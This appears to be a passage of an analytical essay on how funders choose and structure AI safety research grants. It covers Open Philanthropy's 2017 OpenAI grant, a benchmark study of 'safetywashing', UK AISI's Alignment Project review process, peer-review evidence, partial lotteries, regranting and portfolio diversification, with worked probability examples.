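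Safety researchers now audit capable chatbots, which is part of the benefit Christiano hoped for. But debate, one of the methods that preference learning was supposed to lead to, is still experimental.

### The grant to OpenAI

The same dispute surrounds Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant of $30 million to OpenAI, which at the time worked mostly on advancing AI. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) justifies the grant more by the partnership it would create than by what the money would buy. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and help oversee its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy reasoned that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than groups that worked only on reducing risk.

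In its published case for the grant, Open Philanthropy did not discuss whether the funding might speed up dangerous AI. It did disclose that two OpenAI researchers, Christiano and Dario Amodei, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister.

Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that if the money from Open Philanthropy's grant meant little to OpenAI, then OpenAI must have been gaining an endorsement as a safety venture. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. If he was right, the grant could have had a significant effect on AI even if it had little effect on OpenAI's budget, because the endorsement may have helped OpenAI recruit.

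In response to *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?* (Remmelt, 2023), the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt called the grant to OpenAI quite likely the best that Open Philanthropy had made. He would happily accept a 0.001% faster AI race if it made OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment, though he thought the true speed-up was much larger. Another commenter suspected that even a 0.1% speed-up would outweigh that benefit, but was so unsure that a decent counterargument might change their mind. Greenblatt also thought that people who joined OpenAI out of concern for the long-term future had brought powerful AI forward by six months to three years, but he didn't think the grant was responsible for most of them joining.

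In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of its computing power to alignment, which one commenter took as a sign that the grant had paid off. Another pointed out that the promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured so far, which would be a tiny fraction of what it had by 2027. In May 2024, OpenAI dissolved the team responsible for the work.

In an interview quoted in the same discussion, Karnofsky rejected the idea that OpenAI was a negative force but called the question highly debatable. Outsiders can't check what his board seat changed, because little is public about what the board discussed. They also can't observe what OpenAI would have done without the grant. If OpenAI would have raised the same sum elsewhere, the money didn't speed anything up, and the grant's value depends on the board seat and the endorsement.

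Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that Moskovitz, one of the funder's donors along with Tuna, invested in OpenAI's competitor Anthropic in 2021, and that neither the couple nor their foundation owns a stake in OpenAI. The couple moved the Anthropic stake, worth an estimated $500 million, into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025, partly to dispel any perception of a conflict of interest.

### Safetywashing

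Funders could settle these disputes more easily if they could measure how far safety and capability overlap. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to do this for benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. They used "safetywashing" to mean presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety.

They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics and medicine. They rescaled each benchmark to have the same average and spread, and used principal component analysis to find the weights *w* that captured as much as possible of the variation between models. A model's capability score is then

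score = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*₁₂

where each *z* is the model's rescaled result on one benchmark. This single number captured about 71% of the variation. Finally, they checked whether models that ranked higher on capability also ranked higher on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means that the two rankings are identical, and −100% means that one is the reverse of the other.

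| Benchmark | What a high score should mean | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Correct answers about long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 89% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoidance of common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Answers that people prefer | 79% |
| RMS calibration error | Confidence that matches accuracy | 20% |
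| GCG | Resistance to automatically generated jailbreaks | −28% |
| Sycophancy | Willingness to disagree with the user | −67% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lack of knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Around half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with capability, so a company could improve its scores on them just by training a larger model.

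Whether a safety metric also tracks capability can depend as much on its formula as on its topic. The Brier score, a common measure of whether a model's confidence is justified, adds calibration error to a term that shrinks as accuracy rises. A model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its penalty is 0 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A model that is right 95% of the time and always reports 85% confidence is worse calibrated, but its penalty is only 0.1² + 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.06. Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20% for calibration error alone.

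A high correlation doesn't show that work on a topic makes AI more capable. The 2024 debate experiment used QuALITY, but it measured how often judges who hadn't read the stories chose the right answer, not how well the models understood the stories. Researchers can also test a safety method while keeping the model the same. Ren and colleagues replied that conventions like this rarely last. They gave the example of image-recognition tests whose designers controlled for capability, which later researchers stopped doing.

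They acknowledged that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is any good. They also left out interpretability because it lacked established benchmarks, and the models they tested are now more than two years old. They concluded from these results that alignment theory is a counterproductive guide to safety research, which goes well beyond what a study of benchmarks can support.

The paper's more useful advice for funders is to consider what would happen without a grant. A property that improves whenever companies build larger models will probably improve anyway. The paper also lists the wish to appeal to grantmakers as one cause of safetywashing, so a funder who asks only whether a proposal is about safety encourages it.

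### A proposal to filter grants

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) bases a funding rule on this measure. An independent body would help AI companies share computing power and data, charge a fee equal to the expected harm from the resulting speed-up (a Pigouvian tax), and spend the fees on alignment research.

In Kapelko's model, a share ρ of the research money speeds up capability and the rest speeds up safety. The money can help only if

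ρ < *A* / (*A* + *K*)

Here *A* measures how much a dollar of pure safety work helps, and *K* how much a dollar of pure capability work hurts. If the two are equal, the fund can tolerate a spillover of up to 50%. If capability work does nine times as much harm as safety work does good, the limit is 10%. Above the limit, the fund can't succeed by spending more.

A stricter version of the model gives a more pessimistic result because it accounts for the time safety knowledge takes to build up. Quadrupling funding at best halves the time needed to make AI safe, but it can cut the time until AI becomes dangerous to almost a quarter. Beyond some level of spending, any spillover therefore makes more funding counterproductive. Kapelko wants the fund to support only projects whose measured ρ is safely below the limit.

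This spillover is hard to measure. Kapelko admits that there is no agreed test for which interpretability research favours safety over capability, and that work on detecting jailbreaks mirrors work on creating them. Kapelko proposes taking the average spillover per dollar of interpretability research from Ren and colleagues, who didn't measure it. Their figures compare the rankings of finished models, so a correlation of 80% doesn't mean that 80% of a grant spills over into capability. Their method also can't be applied to a proposal, which has no scores to correlate.

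Kapelko argues that even a weak filter would do no worse than today's funders, who don't measure ρ at all. But a filter based on the wrong number could reject useful projects and accept useless ones that have a low correlation. The model is still useful for showing that a larger budget can't make up for badly chosen projects.

### How much spillover cancels a benefit?

According to one commenter on Christiano's post, his critics' case was that his work on preference learning made no difference if others would have developed it anyway, and did harm if they wouldn't have. Christiano replied that doing things sooner matters, and that any harm has to be compared with the benefits. A break-even calculation makes that comparison.

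Suppose dangerous systems are equally likely to arrive at any time in the next five years, and an extra year of preparation would lower the probability of catastrophe by 2 percentage points. Suppose also that the research on the sabotage probe has already succeeded. As before, developers have a 30% chance of adopting the probe, using it in time would lower the probability of catastrophe by one in 10,000, and without the grant someone else would have produced it a year later. Dangerous systems have a 20% chance of arriving during that year, so the grant lowers the probability of catastrophe by 30% × 1/10,000 × 20%, or six in a million.

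If the project also reveals something that speeds up capability research by a fraction *g*, and others would have found this a year later too, dangerous systems arrive about *g* years early. This raises the probability of catastrophe by 2% × *g*. The harm equals the benefit when *g* is 0.03%, which brings the systems forward by less than three hours.

If others would have found the safety part after *T*ₛ years and the capability part after *T*ᶜ years, the break-even point is roughly

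*g* = 0.03% × *T*ₛ / *T*ᶜ

| Others would find the safety part after | Others would find the capability part after | Break-even speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 year | 0.03% |
| 1 month | 1 month | 0.03% |
| 3 years | 1 year | 0.09% |
| 3 years | 1 month | 1.1% |
| 1 month | 1 year | 0.0025% |

Research therefore can't be defended solely on the grounds that others would soon have published the same result. If others would have found both the safety part and the profitable part a month later, the harm and the benefit are each only a twelfth as large as with a one-year lead. The defence works when companies would quickly have found the profitable part themselves but nobody would have produced the safety part for years.

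Under the same assumptions, if preference learning brought dangerous AI forward by four days, in line with Christiano's guess, it must have lowered the probability of catastrophe by about one in 4,600 to break even. If it brought dangerous AI forward by 12 weeks, the middle of Habryka's range for ChatGPT, it must have lowered the probability by about one in 220.

The value of an extra year is the least reliable estimate here. If it is 0.2 percentage points instead of 2, every break-even speed-up is ten times as large. Christiano expects most of the useful safety work to happen when systems are close to being dangerous, which would mean that losing time in 2018 does less harm than losing it later. But many more people now work on capability, so a typical safety project probably adds proportionally less to their progress.

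### Choosing topics, restricting publication and reviewing results

Choosing the topic is the only remedy that works before anyone knows the result. The break-even formula favours topics where companies have little reason to do the safety part themselves. Such topics may also have small capability spillovers, since companies would have a reason to pay for research they expected to make their models more capable. But a topic is an imperfect guide to spillovers. Ren and colleagues found that plausible arguments poorly predicted which benchmarks would track capability, and a study of induction heads doesn't look like research that would lead to a faster model.

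Restricting publication works best against attackers. Security researchers often tell a software maker about a flaw privately and publish it once the maker has had time to fix it, and the same practice suits many jailbreaks. Private disclosure can't protect models people have already downloaded. Secrecy does less to slow the leading AI companies, because they need the safety method and will learn whatever else it reveals. Secrecy also prevents other researchers from checking or building on the work, which removes much of the reason for a public grant.

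A review before release lets someone judge the result itself instead of guessing from the topic. The reviewer may be able to separate the safety work from the part that makes AI more capable, for example by publishing a probe but not a discovery about training that came with it. But if others would produce the same result in a year, a one-month review loses about a twelfth of the benefit of releasing it.

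A review can also come too late. In 2011 an American advisory board asked two journals to withhold details of experiments that had made bird flu spread between ferrets. One of the scientists had already described his results at a conference, and the board accepted revised versions of both papers the following year.

When making a grant, funders can agree with the recipient on a review before results are published. They can name a reviewer with no stake in the project and reserve longer delays for results that would clearly help attackers or speed up training. Funders have less control when they give general support, because the recipient decides what to study and publish. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI general support and sought influence through a seat on its board.

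## How funders choose among proposals

In an open competition, a funder publishes its criteria, invites proposals and asks experts to compare them. UK AISI ran the first round of its Alignment Project this way and published details of the process. Other funders survey experts about which areas matter, give budgets to regrantors, or look for promising people and build grants around them.

### The Alignment Project's first round

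The first round opened on 30 July 2025 and closed six weeks later. UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101, about one in eight, and funded 60 of those (59%). According to DSIT, the winners came from eight countries. UK AISI rejected most applicants at the first stage, when it knew least about each project.

UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* limited the first-stage form to 500 words on the problem and how to solve it, 500 on deliverables and timing, and 200 on the budget. Applicants also listed their five most relevant earlier results. At those limits, 800 applications come to nearly a million words, and the timetable allowed one week to assess them. If every application had two reviewers who each spent 15 minutes on it, the reviews would have taken 400 hours, a full working week for ten people.

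According to UK AISI's *How to apply*, assessors considered five questions:

- Is the proposal relevant to the programme's research priorities?
- Is it feasible within its timeline and budget?
- Does it go beyond incremental improvements to existing work?
- Is it actionable, with clear outputs and a path to use?
- Is the team likely to deliver?

UK AISI listed these criteria without weights, although they can conflict. For example, the more original a proposal is, the harder it is to show that the work will finish on time. Theorists may struggle to show that their work is actionable, a criterion that UK AISI worded in two ways. In the guidance, it asked for tangible outputs in line with its research priorities, and a theorem could meet that requirement. On its website, it asked for outputs that could contribute to real-world applications, policy or safer AI systems.

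The five questions don't include whether the research would happen without the grant. UK AISI does ask this in its smaller Challenge Fund, for which *Grants* invites applicants to propose "research that would not otherwise occur without this funding". Without such a question, a professor with plenty of other money can score well on feasibility and team, even though the grant would make little difference.

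UK AISI then assigned each shortlisted applicant a research sponsor, who helped to improve the theory of change, the plan and the budget over four weeks. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. UK AISI kept the sponsors off the final panel, which was sensible because people who have spent a month improving a proposal will probably want it to win.

Each funder in the coalition could also score applications by its own criteria. OpenAI, which had promised not to influence selection, said its money only increased the number of vetted projects the programme could support, Business Today reports. If so, UK AISI had more proposals worth funding than it could afford, and the budget partly determined which ones were funded.

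The official figures are consistent on the number of awards but less clearly so on the money. In February 2026, UK AISI described £27 million as the total available for alignment research. By August, its website said it had awarded over £27 million to over 60 projects in the first round alone. If the later statement is right, the average grant was about £450,000 and the first round probably used up most of the pool.

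In March, UK AISI still expected to reopen applications that summer, but by August the promised second round had become unlikely. Staff also left, and *Resolution (fka Sequent)*, the announcement of the new organisation that Coefficient Giving later funded, names several founders from the team that had run the Alignment Project. The shortage of money or the loss of staff might explain the change, but this is a guess.

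### How well reviewers predict results

It is too early to know whether UK AISI's reviewers chose well. The best evidence on peer review comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which converts most of its review committees' scores into percentiles. Lower percentiles indicate better applications.

In "Big Names or Big Ideas" (2015), the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha compared reviewers' scores for more than 130,000 grants awarded between 1980 and 2008 with the results of the research. A score one standard deviation worse, or about ten percentile points, was associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications, 19% fewer high-impact publications and 14% fewer patents that built on the work. Scores still predicted results after Li and Agha adjusted for the applicants' earlier publications, grants and institutions, which suggests that reviewers noticed something in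 the proposals beyond the applicants' reputations.

Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall reanalysed the same data in "NIH Peer Review Percentile Scores Are Poorly Predictive of Grant Productivity" (2016). They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores in the best 20%, because NIH funding had become so competitive that proposals with worse scores rarely received it. Within that group, scores predicted productivity poorly. Grants with the very best scores tended to do somewhat better, but results varied enormously among grants with the same score.

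Elizabeth Pier and colleagues (2018) tested whether reviewers agree by having 43 scientists review 25 real grant applications for cancer research in panels modelled on NIH's. Before the panels met, different reviewers' scores for the same application were no more alike than scores for different applications. Reviewers also differed in how they turned a given number of strengths and weaknesses into a score, although they had all received the same instructions.

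These results are more compatible than their titles suggest. Suppose two-thirds of grants receive between one-third and three times the typical number of citations. If two grants differ by one standard deviation in score, and the better-scored one has the expected advantage that Li and Agha found, it will receive more citations only about 54% of the time. This is little better than chance, which is consistent with Fang and colleagues' findings. But a funder choosing thousands of grants would still gain from using the scores, because small advantages add up.

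All three studies also looked at a narrow range of applications. Li and Agha had results only for research that NIH had funded. NIH had eventually funded all 25 projects in Pier's experiment, some after the applicants revised a rejected version. Reviewers might be good at rejecting hopeless applications but poor at ranking strong ones, and these studies could test only how well they ranked strong ones. The studies therefore cast more doubt on the Alignment Project's choice of 60 winners from a shortlist of 101 than on its rejection of the weakest applications at the first stage.

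More reviewers help only if individual reviewers agree to some extent. If the scores of any two reviewers have a correlation of *r*, the average of *n* reviewers' scores has a reliability of

*nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Reliability here is the expected correlation between that average and the average from another group of *n* reviewers. If *r* is 0.2, the reliability is 20% for one reviewer, 43% for three and 71% for ten. If *r* is zero, as it roughly was in Pier's experiment, reliability stays at zero however many reviewers the funder recruits. An extra reviewer is therefore probably more useful when the applications vary widely in quality than when the remaining applications are all strong.

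Predicting which projects will succeed is probably harder in alignment research than in medicine, because reviewers have seen fewer projects succeed or fail. Citations are also a doubtful measure of success. A heavily cited safety paper may do nothing to reduce harm, so even reviewers who could predict citations perfectly might choose the wrong projects.

### What a partial lottery would fix

Fang and Casadevall proposed a partial lottery in another 2016 paper. Reviewers decide which applications deserve funding, and a random draw chooses among them if there isn't enough money for all. Since 2013, the Health Research Council of New Zealand has used a draw for its Explorer Grants, which support unconventional ideas. The British Academy began testing the method for its small research grants in 2022.

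UK AISI could have used a partial lottery for its shortlist of 101 proposals. If, for example, its reviewers had strongly favoured 30 and clearly disliked 11, it could have funded the 30, rejected the 11 and chosen another 30 at random from the remaining 60.

With a lottery, reviewers would no longer have to argue over differences they can't reliably judge, and famous applicants would have no advantage in the draw. A lottery would also help a funder learn what its grants achieve. Winners and losers would differ only by chance, so any later difference between them that is too large to be luck must be due to the grant. The funder would have to guess much less about what applicants would have done without the money.

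The funder would not learn much from a single round, however. If about half of each group later produced a useful result, the difference in success rates between 30 winners and 30 losers would have a margin of error of about 25 percentage points. Pooling ten such rounds would reduce it to about 8 points.

A lottery gives only limited protection to ideas that most experts find strange, because reviewers can still reject them before the draw. It also discards whatever the reviewers know about the middle group, though that loss would be small if scores predict results as weakly as they do at NIH. Someone would still have to check each project for possible harm before the draw, because chance is a poor way to decide whether to fund research that might speed up dangerous AI.

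### Asking experts which areas matter

Before inviting proposals, a funder has to decide which research areas to include. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) tried to help with this choice in *Expert Survey*, which they conducted for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The survey covered 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security. Of the 515 researchers they invited, 53 rated at least one area.

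Respondents rated their agreement with two claims about each area from 1 to 5. The importance claim was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The tractability claim was that an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable advances. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to rank the 76 areas that had at least three ratings for each claim. The number of raters is in brackets.

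| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 1 |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 2 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 4 |
| Detecting hidden or unmeasured abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 6 |
| Mechanistic understanding of models' reasoning | 5.00 (3) | 3.50 (4) | 12 |
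| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 (8) | 4.00 (7) | 13 |
| Debate | 4.10 (10) | 3.50 (10) | 32 |
| Finding out what a model knows but doesn't report | 4.25 (8) | 3.25 (8) | 39 |
| Controlling access to models | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 44 |
| Analysing features and circuits inside networks | 3.43 (7) | 3.17 (6) | 60 |

The top ranks are based on very few ratings. Three people rated the importance of the winning area, and all gave it a 5. If one had given it a 3, the area would have fallen to sixth place. The result for detecting hidden abilities is more reliable because 16 people rated that area and largely agreed.

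The definition of tractability penalises slow and expensive research. Suppose one research line makes modest progress with every $10 million, while another needs $100 million and six years before it produces anything measurable. The second would probably score badly on tractability even if it would eventually prevent far more harm per dollar. Mechanistic understanding of models' reasoning received the highest possible rating for importance, but only 3.5 for tractability. If its tractability rating had matched the winning area's 4.25, it would have tied for first place.

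O'Brien and colleagues recognised this problem and listed important areas with low tractability separately. A funder who used only the main ranking would miss these areas. Besides mechanistic reasoning, they include protecting a model's weights from theft, securing the supply chain for AI hardware and software, and finding information that a model has learned but that doesn't appear in its answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such areas need larger programmes lasting several years.

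A less obvious flaw in the definition of importance is that problems with very different stakes can get the same score. A respondent could strongly agree that solving one problem would reduce the risk of an accident that kills 200 people, and that solving another would reduce the risk of an accident that might kill everyone, and both would score 5. The ranking therefore can't show which area offers the most benefit per dollar, even if every respondent judged correctly.

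Respondents also chose which categories to rate and were asked to choose those they knew well, so many may have rated their own fields. This makes it less encouraging that 52 of the 53 found at least one area both important and tractable. Even so, ratings for the analysis of features and circuits, a central part of mechanistic interpretability, varied more than those for almost any other area. Respondents agreed much more about testing and applying interpretability methods, which fits the field's later turn towards proxy tasks.

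*AI Security Priorities* (2026), from the research organisation RAND and the security company Irregular, gives some support to the distinction between what is important and what is easy to advance. It collected the views of more than 20 experts, who named the ten most important priorities and the ten most cost-effective. The cost-effectiveness score combined importance with the effort required and how much others were already doing, which the earlier survey had not asked about directly.

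Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026) reports that the most cost-effective priorities were shared resources, assessment protocols and incident response practices. The most important priorities tended to need government action or deep technical research, and many were among the hardest to carry out. Both groups of experts saw confidential computing, which protects data and models during use, as important but difficult.

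The agreement between the two rankings is useful, but they are not fully independent, since both drew on specialists in related fields. Irregular also works on security for AI companies and governments, so it has an interest in more spending on the subject. Neither ranking helps much with individual proposals, because a weak project in a promising area may be worth less than an excellent one in a lower-ranked area.

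### Letting one person decide

Regranting doesn't require reviewers to agree. On Manifund, each regrantor can support a project without persuading anyone else. This can be much faster than a competition and can help unusual projects.

Suppose only 20% of experts would support an original project. A panel of five that decides by majority would have about a 6% chance of approving it. If the same five experts were regrantors, each with their own budget and deciding independently, there would be a 67% chance that at least one would fund it. But regranting makes it easier to fund a bad project. If 10% of experts would mistakenly support a harmful project, the panel would approve it about 1% of the time, while at least one regrantor would fund it 41% of the time. Regranting is therefore better suited to projects that could at worst waste money than to projects that might do serious harm.

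*Why I funded PIBBSS* explains why a regrantor gave $25,000 in 2024 to PIBBSS, which helps experienced academics from other fields move into AI safety. The regrantor, who worked for the training programme MATS, thought PIBBSS supported speculative basic research that other institutions neglected. The regrantor also praised its record of finding people with new approaches, including a legal scholar who studied AI companies' liability for harm.

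The regrantor also worried that PIBBSS seemed to be moving towards mainstream interpretability, that its selection process might not be the best, and that, because its budget was large, the grant would make less difference than one to a smaller project. The regrantor gave only the minimum the project had asked for, so that other donors would have time to consider it.

Because the explanation was public, people who knew PIBBSS could respond. Nora Ammann, who had led it until that June, wrote that she had not been entirely happy with its research output after two years. She had concluded that theorists need experiments to judge whether they are making progress. Applicants to a closed panel rarely get to answer its doubts in public, where other funders could read their replies.

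The same case shows some weaknesses of regranting. The regrantor admitted to not knowing how to evaluate speculative basic research and relied on PIBBSS to choose the researchers, so the original funder's choice was delegated twice. The regrantor declared no conflict of interest, but worked for a similar programme and knew and respected one of PIBBSS's directors. Such connections are hard to avoid in a small field. Manifund has reviewed its own regrants to try to find out whether regrantors choose better projects than panels do.

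### Funding people rather than projects

A funder can also choose people and let them decide what to study. The best-known evidence for this approach is "Incentives and Creativity" (2011), by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso. The paper studied the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a charity that then funded biomedical scientists for renewable five-year terms. HHMI let its investigators change direction, and its first review was fairly forgiving. NIH grants, by contrast, typically lasted three to five years and paid for a particular project.

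Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed in the mid-1990s with 393 winners of prestigious early-career awards who did not become HHMI investigators. They weighted the comparison so that the two groups had similar records before the appointments. The HHMI investigators then published 39% more papers than expected, and 96% more papers in the most cited 1%. They also produced more papers that did worse than anything they had published before, and they explored more new topics. These results are consistent with greater freedom leading them to take more risks.

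However, HHMI did not appoint investigators at random, and its judges may have recognised promise that didn't appear in a publication record. HHMI investigators also received more money and prestige, so the study can't show how much of the difference was due to freedom. It supports generous, patient funding for exceptional scientists as a package, but it doesn't show that any researcher will do better without a plan.

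The Alignment Project is closer to the NIH model. UK AISI normally pays its grantees monthly after they do the work, provided they report on agreed milestones, and it checks at the end whether they achieved the agreed outcomes. This protects public money, but a researcher who discovers in the third month that the original idea was wrong has to renegotiate the plan or continue work that no longer seems worthwhile.

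Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution is closer to the HHMI model. The grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation, according to *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Of the $160 million, $108 million is guaranteed and $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs, not on research results. Resolution plans to give its research directors substantial freedom over what they study and whom they hire, and it also has a small regranting budget. In Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026), Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, calls the grant its largest yet for technical AI safety. The grant is more than four times the size of the Alignment Project's pool.

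HHMI chose among scientists with long records in an established field, and few alignment researchers have comparable records. Funding people rather than projects also favours those who are already well known. Resolution acknowledges that a shortage of experienced researchers who could found new organisations limits how much money the field can use, and that its own recruiting may worsen the shortage.

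### The shortage of grantmakers

Coefficient Giving believes that its staff capacity also limits how much it can fund. While recruiting in May 2026, it expected a new AI grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly over $100 million. It warned that with one fewer grantmaker, that money would usually go unspent for another year. It had closed one open call for proposals so that its staff could spend more time finding gaps in the field and people to fill them.

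One critic doubted that the shortage was real. The Survival and Flourishing Fund hires people for a month or two to give millions of dollars to organisations that look good and need money. The critic argued that Coefficient Giving could do the same if this works, and that the Survival and Flourishing Fund should stop if it doesn't.

Coefficient Giving replied that a good organisation may lack money because it wants to depend less on one donor, because its extra work would not be valuable enough, or because it has only recently found a use for more funds. Some organisations were waiting for Coefficient's staff to look at them. The new staff would also spend much of their time on strategy and on finding founders, which takes longer than judging applications.

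The critic has a point about organisations waiting for funding. If dangerous systems are equally likely to arrive at any time in the next five years, a year's delay reduces the chance that the work will be done in time by about a fifth. Waiting a year for a careful investigation is then worthwhile only if the investigation makes the grant at least 25% more valuable. A quick judgement may be enough to renew support for a group with a strong record, but a new organisation whose work might speed up AI deserves more scrutiny.

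The grantmakers' backgrounds have also drawn criticism. In 2025 a critic who had led an AI policy group examined the careers of AI safety staff at five large funders and found nobody who had worked as a grantmaker at a traditional foundation. The critic had previously managed competitions for homelessness funding, in which judges awarded points for measurable results, such as the share of clients who gained health insurance. The critic argued that AI safety funders should publish similar criteria and explain any decision to depart from them.

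The complaint was mainly about policy grants, and the critic had a personal interest, having sought such funding. UK AISI already publishes criteria for alignment research, though it doesn't assign points to them. Points would make it easier to see why a funder chose one project over another, but wouldn't necessarily lead to better choices. Pier's reviewers used a common scoring scale and still disagreed. Alignment research also has few measures as clear as enrolment in health insurance.

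Grantmakers find it hard to learn from experience because they lack clear measures of success. A charity that fights malaria can see whether infections fall, but an AI safety funder can't observe a catastrophe that its grants prevented. Coefficient Giving points to more than a decade of grants and to private information about what its grantees have achieved. This record should help it judge whether a team does what it promised, but it is much weaker evidence that the work reduced the risk.

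Many grantmakers and applicants know one another. To show that experience wasn't always necessary, Coefficient Giving named four people it had hired early in their careers, and a reader pointed out that all four had attended Harvard or Oxford. A funder that recruits from a few universities and hears about projects through friends may overlook good applicants elsewhere and find it harder to reject a colleague's proposal.

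Replacing insiders with outsiders also means losing expertise. In "Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation" (2017), Danielle Li found that NIH reviewers favoured applicants whose work was related to their own, but were also better at judging the quality of that work. Overall, the benefit of their knowledge slightly outweighed the harm from their bias.

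## Spreading money across many research lines

A funder that judges every proposal on its own merits can still end up with a poor set of grants. The grants might all depend on the same doubtful assumption, or the funder might have turned down an unusual project that would have been worth more than all the others combined. It can notice such problems only by looking at its whole portfolio of grants.

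### A few successes earn most of the return

Scherer and Harhoff (2000), in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, examined eight data sets on inventions and innovations from companies and universities. Depending on the data set, the top 10% earned between 48% and 93% of the total return.

Suppose a funder makes 100 grants of $1 million each, which return $300 million in total. If the best ten earn 93% of that, the other 90 return only $21 million, less than a quarter of their cost. An auditor who examined the grants one at a time would find that most had lost money, even though the funder got back three times what it spent overall. Scherer and Harhoff concluded that nobody should condemn a technology programme just because it produces many failures, and that the few big successes deserve the most attention.

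In this example, rejecting a bad grant saves at most $1 million, while rejecting one of the best ten gives up nearly $28 million on average. A funder who can't tell the two apart in advance has good reason to accept many failures.

Even a large portfolio depends heavily on luck. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, drew 40 sets of 100 payoffs from the same skewed distribution. The best payoff in a set averaged $334,532 but ranged from $58,010 to $1,065,124. Two equally skilled funders who each make 100 grants could therefore have best results that differ by a factor of 18.

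These figures concern commercial returns, and nobody has comparable ones for alignment research. Open Philanthropy nevertheless applied the same reasoning to its giving in general. In *Hits-based giving*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that the organization was open to supporting work that was more than 90% likely to fail. He considered a $1 million grant that would certainly prevent 500 deaths no better than one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. His examples of past hits included the Rockefeller Foundation's crop research, which led to the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick's funding of early work on the contraceptive pill.

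When choosing grants, Karnofsky didn't require strong evidence or expert agreement, because an idea that already had both would probably have other funders. He also wanted few people involved in each decision, since a compromise among many is usually defensible but rarely extraordinary.

### When hits become an excuse

A funder with this philosophy can explain any run of failures by saying that the next grant may be the hit. The features Karnofsky expected in a great grant, such as thin evidence, sceptical experts and enthusiastic friends of the funder, are also common in careless ones. He acknowledged this risk but replied that a good funder admits its doubts, studies the case against its ideas and doesn't deceive people. Outsiders can check some of these habits, but a funder could have all of them and never fund a hit.

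A better way to evaluate hits-based funding is to count the hits. Wildeford (2016), in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, proposed such a study eight months after Karnofsky's essay and offered $1,500 for it. For the count to be informative, the funder has to state in advance what qualifies as a hit, how long one should take and how often it expects one. If 10% of grants are hits, the chance of 30 failures in a row is about 4%. If the funder expects 1%, it would take about 300 failures to cast similar doubt on the claim. A funder that expects one hit in 100 but makes only 20 large grants has too few results to test its claim, so it needs to defend each grant with predictions that could be proved wrong sooner.

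The argument for hits also depends on a failed grant wasting only the money spent on it. A project that speeds up dangerous AI could do far more damage than that, and the harm from a few such projects could outweigh the benefits of many successes. Karnofsky advised considering the worst plausible outcome as well as the best.

### Research lines that fail together

If a funder supports ten independent research lines, each with a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. But suppose all ten depend on one assumption, for example that a model's aims can be read from its activations. If the assumption has a 50% chance of being true, and each line has an independent 10% chance of success if it is true, each line still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance of at least one success falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰), or about 33%.

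The difference grows as the funder adds lines. The last column shows the results if half the lines depend on one assumption and the other half on an unrelated one.

| Number of lines | All independent | One shared assumption | Two assumptions, half the lines on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 33% | 37% |
| 20 | 64% | 44% | 55% |
| 50 | 92% | Just under 50% | 71% |

If every research line depends on the same assumption, and that assumption has a 50% chance of being true, no amount of money can raise the chance that at least one line succeeds above 50%. A funder that already has 20 such lines gains only 0.6 percentage points from adding another. A line that doesn't need the assumption would add 1.1 points, even if its own chance of success were just 2%. A panel that ranked the two proposals by their individual chances of success would therefore choose the one that adds less.

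When research lines depend on a shared assumption, the resulting correlation matters most if one success is enough. It doesn't change the average number of successes, so a funder that values each later success as much as the first loses nothing on average, though its results will vary more.

Research lines with scientifically quite different methods, such as probes, sparse autoencoders and debate, may also all depend on the same few companies choosing to use them. Adding a fourth method with the same dependence doesn't protect a funder against the risk that those companies won't.

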